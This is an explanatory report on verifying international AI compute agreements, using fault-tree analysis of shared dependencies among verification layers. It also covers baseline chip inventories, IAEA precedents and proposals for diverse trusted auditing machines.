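Adding or improving measures that share the same dependency cannot bring the total below 5 per cent. Adding a mediocre measure without that dependency helps much more than making all three existing measures nearly perfect.

The effect is even greater when the parts are very reliable. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three backup components that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion cases. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 cases, 10,000 times as often.

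The shared dependency matters less when the measures are poor. If each measure missed half of all violations, three independent ones would together miss 12.5 per cent. If all three relied on a shared dependency that failed 5 per cent of the time, that figure would rise to 16.9 per cent. An inspectorate with measures this poor might do better to improve them first.

These calculations assume that the state does not know when the dependency has failed. A government that had secretly broken into the trusted computers would know, and could wait until then to start training. Its chance of escaping detection would then be 20 per cent if two of the three measures needed the computers, and 100 per cent if all three did. The average of 5.76 per cent is well under the 50 per cent limit on β for path A in the Jülich example, but it would not deter a state that knows all three measures have failed. Unannounced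 checks of the computers would help, partly because the state could not be sure that its intrusion still worked.

A good average across routes can mislead for a similar reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that at the weakest point, because a violator will cheat there. This is an approximation, since the weakest point might be too expensive to use, or a state might split a violation into smaller ones. To guard against splitting, the paper suggests setting the threshold for each part of the system at, for example, half the threshold for the whole.

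### Missing routes, missing dependencies and invented probabilities

Cut sets cover only the routes that analysts have listed. The illustration leaves out computing rented in a country that has not joined the agreement. Inspectors there might have no chips to reconcile, no work to re-run and no way to receive reports from staff. The route would then go unwatched even if no layer failed, and the cut sets for the two listed routes would not change.

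An unrecorded dependency can be just as serious. Suppose that the results of all five measures go to one office, *H*, which decides whether to raise an alarm. If the office is overworked or a spy has infiltrated it, it might not raise an alarm even when inspectors have collected good evidence. Adding *H* to the analysis would give the declared-centre route the minimal cut sets {*H*}, {*I*, *W*} and {*T*, *W*}, and the hidden-site route {*H*} and {*I*, *S*, *W*}. A failure at *H* alone could therefore prevent detection on both routes, although the original analysis found no single failure that could prevent it on either.

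Fault trees for machinery also leave out unforeseen human actions. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against modelling these because the list of possible actions would be almost endless. An AI inspectorate cannot ignore them, because a government that wants to train a model in secret will look for actions that the inspectors did not foresee. The inspectorate could ask a separate team to act as the violator and try to defeat the measures, then add what the team found to the tree. This would make the tree more complete, but nobody could show that it was finished.

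The probabilities are also uncertain. The 20 and 5 per cent figures above are invented, and nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate the real ones. AI inspectors would have even less experience than Listner and colleagues had for undeclared nuclear facilities. Analysts should be suspicious of very small results. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of one in a billion or less "fictitious", because analysts who get them have generally missed a more likely cause.

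A discouraging risk estimate can also do harm by putting people off the method. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis because of that result until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

If the same inventory failure affects both routes, the declared-centre route is completely unwatched at least as often as the hidden-site route, whatever the probabilities and even if the failures are related. This is because the hidden-site route is unwatched only when *I*, *S* and *W* all fail, and the failure of *I* and *W* is enough to leave the declared-centre route unwatched. For example, if *I*, *T*, *S* and *W* each fail independently 5 per cent of the time, the declared-centre route is unwatched about 0.49 per cent of the time and the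 hidden-site route 0.0125 per cent, though these figures are no better than the assumptions behind them. The conclusion would not hold for previously hidden chips, because the inventory could be wrong about them and accurate about the declared centre.

Analysts can also test a tree against past failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend checking whether the tree includes each recorded failure and, if not, finding out why. For an AI agreement, suitable tests would include Iraq's omission of whole sites from its declaration and the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments. If the tree leaves out false declarations or unreliable customs records, analysts should add them before calculating anything.

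## Shared dependencies in published AI verification proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers "largely independent". The paper divides verification into four tasks, and a set of measures counts as a layer only if it covers all of them. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the state describes its declared AI work truthfully;
- the models, data and code in that work follow the rules;
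- nobody does undeclared work at known sites;
- there are no hidden sites.

A complete layer could therefore verify an agreement on its own. Six complete layers would give inspectors five backups if none of them shared a dependency, and fewer if some did.

### What the six layers need

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep signed records of the chip's work. Chips might also block forbidden work, which would make a hidden data centre useless to a violator. But the paper expresses doubt that the features of current chips would withstand a hostile government, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It also states that inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of informants and satellite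 images. The on-chip layer therefore depends on other detection measures to work against hidden sites.

Two more layers use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips, and analog sensors measure things like power use. Trusted computers analyze both kinds of data and, for the sensor layer, also re-run samples of the declared work. The paper suggests small "trusted clusters", where the inspectors supply and operate the machines and the state controls what information leaves the building. If one cluster served both layers, a spy who got into it could falsify the results of both.

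The two off-chip layers may also overlap in another way. The best taps would capture all the traffic between chips, but they would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Simpler taps would capture only part of the traffic, and the paper suggests that they might be more of a supplement to re-running than a guarantee on their own.

The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They work best when many people know about a project. The paper counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A state that used a small, carefully vetted team would weaken all three at once, and teams may shrink anyway as AI takes over engineering work. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or break into computers without the state's permission. The state could obstruct the other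 two layers, because interviewers need access to staff and whistleblower programmes work best if employees regularly meet inspectors in person.

The next table applies this to chips that a state bought before the agreement and never declared.

| Layer | Main needs at a declared site | Use against chips hidden before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Secure chips and honest manufacturers | Little, because older chips may lack the features |
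| Network taps | Readable traffic and trusted computers | None until someone finds the chips |
| Analog sensors | Accurate readings and trusted computers | None until someone finds the chips |
| Whistleblowers | Informed staff who can safely reach inspectors | Possible if someone at the hidden site reports it |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Possible if inspectors know whom to interview |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepts or access to computers | Possible without the state's help |

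The off-chip layers would address hidden sites by tracking every chip from the factory until its destruction. The paper acknowledges that chips already in use would be hard to include. For those chips, only three of the six layers remain, and all three are weaker if few people know about the covert activity.

### How far the claim of independence holds

The paper makes this claim because the layers work in different ways and have different weaknesses, and because the researchers could outline a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified. The researchers also argue that the layers protect one another. For example, a state that wanted to defeat the security features of its chips would need people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design at the factory. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that a design change requires several approvals,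 so many employees would normally know about it, and any of them could report it.

This argument works well for elaborate attacks but less well for leaving chips off a list, which might require only a few officials and warehouse workers. The layers would also still share some needs. According to an appendix to the paper, many of the technical measures face the same security problems and might share solutions. That would save money, but if every device used the same start-up software, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all.

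The claim that the layers are independent therefore holds better between the technical layers and those that work through people than within either group. Other designs also rely on a trusted computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a scheme that would need special verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides had verified.

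### How much rests on the first count

Because Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new chip, they would search for hidden capacity only once, at the start. The baseline inventory would therefore have to be almost perfect. The table shows what different levels of completeness would mean for the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It assumes the worst case, in which one violator controls everything the inventory missed, and uses the draft treaty's estimate of training speed.

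| Share of capacity in the inventory | H100-equivalents missed | Time for them to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,010,000 | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 202,000 | 83 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 2,020 | 6 days |
| 99.999% | 202 | 58 days |

No plausible count would be accurate enough to rule out a banned run under this limit. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a 99.9 per cent inventory might be adequate, because the 20,200 H100-equivalents it missed would need about 19 months to reach the limit.

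A single search would also be enough only if no new chips escaped tracking later. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that chips become easier to steal in transit as the number needed for a violation falls, although they think tracking would not break down at any particular size. Some searching would therefore have to continue.

Scher and colleagues explain in more detail how governments might make the first count. Owners would have to report their clusters, and national authorities would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. International inspectors would check samples of those records. Before the agreement took effect, each government would also use its intelligence agencies to estimate what the others had.

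Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for clusters of different sizes. At 100 H100-equivalents, they do not rate satellite images or electricity monitoring as even partly useful for international checks. The methods they still rate as very useful are mandatory reporting, inspections, supply-chain tracking, black-market monitoring and whistleblower programmes. But a violator would not report its cluster, and inspectors need a reason to visit a building, so finding a small cluster would depend mainly on sales records, intelligence about illegal trade, and informants.

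The sales records also have gaps, because a manufacturer may accurately record the sale of a smuggled chip but list only a front company in another country as the buyer.

The proposed schedule would also leave time for some banned training runs before clusters had to be registered. Owners would have to register clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run to train a new model. But the draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower. A cluster of 100 could reach that limit in 12 days, so it could finish eight such runs before its registration was due.

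### Initial declarations in North Korea and South Africa

The IAEA has faced this problem with nuclear material. When a comprehensive safeguards agreement begins, the state submits an initial report of its material, which the IAEA checks through ad hoc inspections. Rockwood and colleagues explain that during these inspections, inspectors may go wherever the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material, whereas routine inspections are limited to agreed points.

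In its 1992 report, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the site, and the mixture of isotopes indicated that North Korea had done so more than once. US satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that might contain waste from the work.

In 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of undeclared locations in North Korea, the only time it has made such a demand, according to Rockwood and colleagues. North Korea refused, and refused again after the IAEA's Board declared access "essential and urgent". The Board then reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA had shown that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but could not establish how much plutonium was missing from it.

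South Africa had once proposed that the IAEA should concern itself only with material that a state reports, but it later became a test of whether inspectors could check that a state's declaration was complete. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear bombs, and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors compared the operating records of its enrichment plants with the uranium it had declared, visited former weapons sites and talked to people who had worked there. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

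The physical evidence that exposed North Korea has no close counterpart for AI. No laboratory test on a declared chip can show whether its owner has undeclared ones. The South African method would transfer better, because inspectors could compare a state's declaration with the past output of chip factories. They might even have an advantage, since foreign companies hold many of the relevant records, which the state would find harder to falsify. But the records would only show how many chips existed, not where they were.

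Both cases also depended on access. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors broad rights during the first count, and the parties would have to decide in advance what happens if a state refuses.

### What chip tracking and informants depend on

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both AI chips and the construction of data centres. Besides the difficulty of spotting hidden sites, they have practical reasons for tracking chips instead of data centres. Computing other than AI accounts for over 80 per cent of data centre electricity, so inspectors who visited every data centre would mostly find ordinary servers. They would also need access to buildings that run secret government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make AI chips.

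They recommend both chip tracking and a baseline inventory, but both measures depend on manufacturers' records. Inspectors would use these records to reconstruct where old chips went, and similar records to follow new ones. If a manufacturer falsified them, both measures could fail. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes a worst case in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. American inspectors would have to consider that possibility for chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.

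Staff reports and intelligence do not depend on an inventory, so they could reveal that an inventory is false. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the reliability of these methods unclear. Both methods have good precedent, but nobody can predict whether employees in a particular country would talk.

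The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Most countries could not monitor the United States or China themselves, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they could trust each of the two to watch the other. For those countries, the intelligence layer would then depend on two governments that are parties to the agreement. If the two quietly tolerated each other's violations, the other countries might never learn of them.

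### Where eight proposals put their effort

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and marked which types of measure each included. They concluded that the proposals focus more on known facilities than on new chips and hidden capacity. The table totals these marks.

| Task | Types of measure compared | Proposals with at least one | Total marks | Share of possible marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
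| Prevent violations at known facilities | 15 | 8 | 56 | 47% |
| Control new chips | 11 | 8 | 34 | 39% |
| Find hidden capacity | 8 | 6 | 30 | 47% |

The totals support their conclusion, but the last column does not clearly support it. Known facilities have the most marks partly because the comparison divides the measures for them into more types. Hidden capacity has an equal share of its possible marks. A clearer sign that hidden capacity is neglected is that the two proposals with no measure against it are both plans for complete agreements with numerical limits on training, which would have to be enforced.

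A mark also shows only that a proposal includes a measure, not how much work went into it. The eight proposals are not all independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of three of them.

The chip location registry and on-site inspectors each appear in seven proposals, and no measure appears in more. Almost every design would therefore suffer if the registry started from an inaccurate chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this does not mean researchers should concentrate on detecting hidden sites, since progress there may be harder than on the other tasks.

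### Whether ranking routes would move effort

Two hypothetical states illustrate when ranking by route would change an inspectorate's plans. State A has chip factories and 2 million declared H100-equivalents in 40 data centres. State B has 400 declared H100-equivalents, split between two universities, and a busy port where traders re-export computer equipment. If inspectors visited each declared site 12 times a year, A would receive 480 visits and B 24.

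| Technical objective | Priority in state A | Priority in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Detect undeclared work at declared sites | High: 2,000 chips, or 0.1% of the total, could finish a banned run in 6 days | Low: a banned run would occupy every declared chip for 29 days |
| Detect losses from chip factories | High | None |
| Detect unreported imports | Medium | High |
| Detect hidden sites | High | High |
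| Detect computing rented abroad | Low: there is plenty at home | High |

In state A, the ranking would take little effort away from the data centres. Inspectors might spend less of each visit counting chips and more checking what the chips had done, and they would add visits to the factories. The emphasis that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the eight proposals suits a country like state A.

State B's universities, by contrast, could hardly stop all their other AI work for a month without anyone noticing, so four visits a year might be enough. Inspectors could use the other 20 to examine port records, question equipment dealers and visit suspicious buildings. They would also need help from cloud companies in other countries.

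The baseline inventory matters in both states, but for different reasons. In A, an error of 0.1 per cent would hide 2,000 chips. In B, the same percentage of the declared stock is less than one chip, and the main risk is a shipment that was never recorded in the inventory, which a second count of the universities' chips would not reveal.

### Making a second inventory

One remedy is to compile a second inventory from separate records. If the first came from chip designers' sales records, the second might use deliveries of memory chips, server makers' warranty claims or information from repair shops. Scher and colleagues include the repair trade in their plans to monitor the black market, because chips that pass through repair shops could end up in unmonitored clusters.

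Two lists can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the first list contains *n*₁ clusters, the second contains *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one list has 900 clusters, the other has 800, and 720 appear on both, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. Together the lists contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different clusters, so about 20 are missing from both.

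This works only if clusters missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the second. If a government had deliberately kept 50 more clusters off both lists, the calculation would still give 1,000, and inspectors would look for 20 missing clusters when there were 70. The method therefore measures careless omissions well but deliberate ones poorly. A small estimate of missing clusters would not prove that a state was honest, though a large one would still be a warning.

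There appears to be no published estimate of the cost. Much of the difficulty would be commercial secrecy, since the second inventory would need extensive records from competing companies. Scher and colleagues propose showing international inspectors only samples of sales data, which would let them check individual entries but not build a complete list. The nearest existing model is Epoch AI's database of chip owners, which draws on public information and leaves more than a fifth of the world's capacity without a named owner.

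### Using different trusted machines

Cankaya proposes a way to avoid relying on one trusted computer. Network taps would compute hashes, which are short codes calculated from data, of a data centre's traffic. The inspectors would receive only the codes, and the state would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose some codes at random, and the state would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed auditing room at the data centre. If the state had altered the data, it would no longer match the codes.

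At least three sets of computers would then examine the same evidence. The state would trust one set, the inspectors another and a third party a third. The computers would compare results before anything left the room, and any disagreement would block the release and start an investigation. To get a false "compliant" result through, the state would have to corrupt both sets it did not supply, whereas in a simpler system it might need to corrupt only one computer.

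The protection depends on differences between the machines. Cankaya says they must use independently sourced parts and should not share much code or have similar designs, or one flaw could affect them all. The inspectors and the state would both have to trust some simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal, but they could examine those under a microscope.

The three sets of machines would still all depend on the taps for evidence, so a state that got data past the taps could deceive all three. They also wouldn't address chips outside the inventory. And a state might cause disagreements on purpose and blame them on technical faults, so the parties would have to agree in advance how to investigate any disagreement.

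Inspectors could check the state's records by re-running a random sample of the computations. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1 per cent were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers do not grow with the size of the data centre, and the auditing equipment might fit into three server racks.

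Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $630 billion, so 1 per cent would be about $6.3 billion. The hardware's true value is probably lower because newer chips provide more computing for the money. Nobody has yet measured what the system would cost.

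By mid-2026 researchers had built or tested some of the parts:

- Companies already sell network taps, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and record its traffic.
- Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, though it used a programmable switch. Cankaya thinks an agreement would need a version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody had made.
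- Cankaya wrote software that exactly reproduced the calculations of a small language model, but had not made it efficient.
- The engineering company Amodo Design had begun experiments on verifiably wiping a computer's memory.

The complete system had not yet been built. Cryptography might eventually replace the auditing room by letting a state prove a result without revealing the data, but such proofs are still slow to produce. In one test, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) took more than 13 minutes on a single AI chip.

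### Measures that need no inventory

Diverse machines would protect the checks at known sites, but to find unknown sites, inspectors need measures that work even if the inventory is wrong, such as whistleblower programmes, intelligence, satellite searches and challenge inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. They need no new technology, but employees would need safe ways to report, and perhaps financial rewards. The state would want limits on what employees could reveal, because their reports could also expose military or commercial secrets.

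These measures can also support one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, so the state might have to hire one of them, whose employees could report the work. An underground site would be less unusual, but it would still need builders, who could also report it.

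A small site would need far fewer people, perhaps only a handful for a hundred H100s. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would probably depend on one of those people talking or on an intelligence agency already monitoring them.
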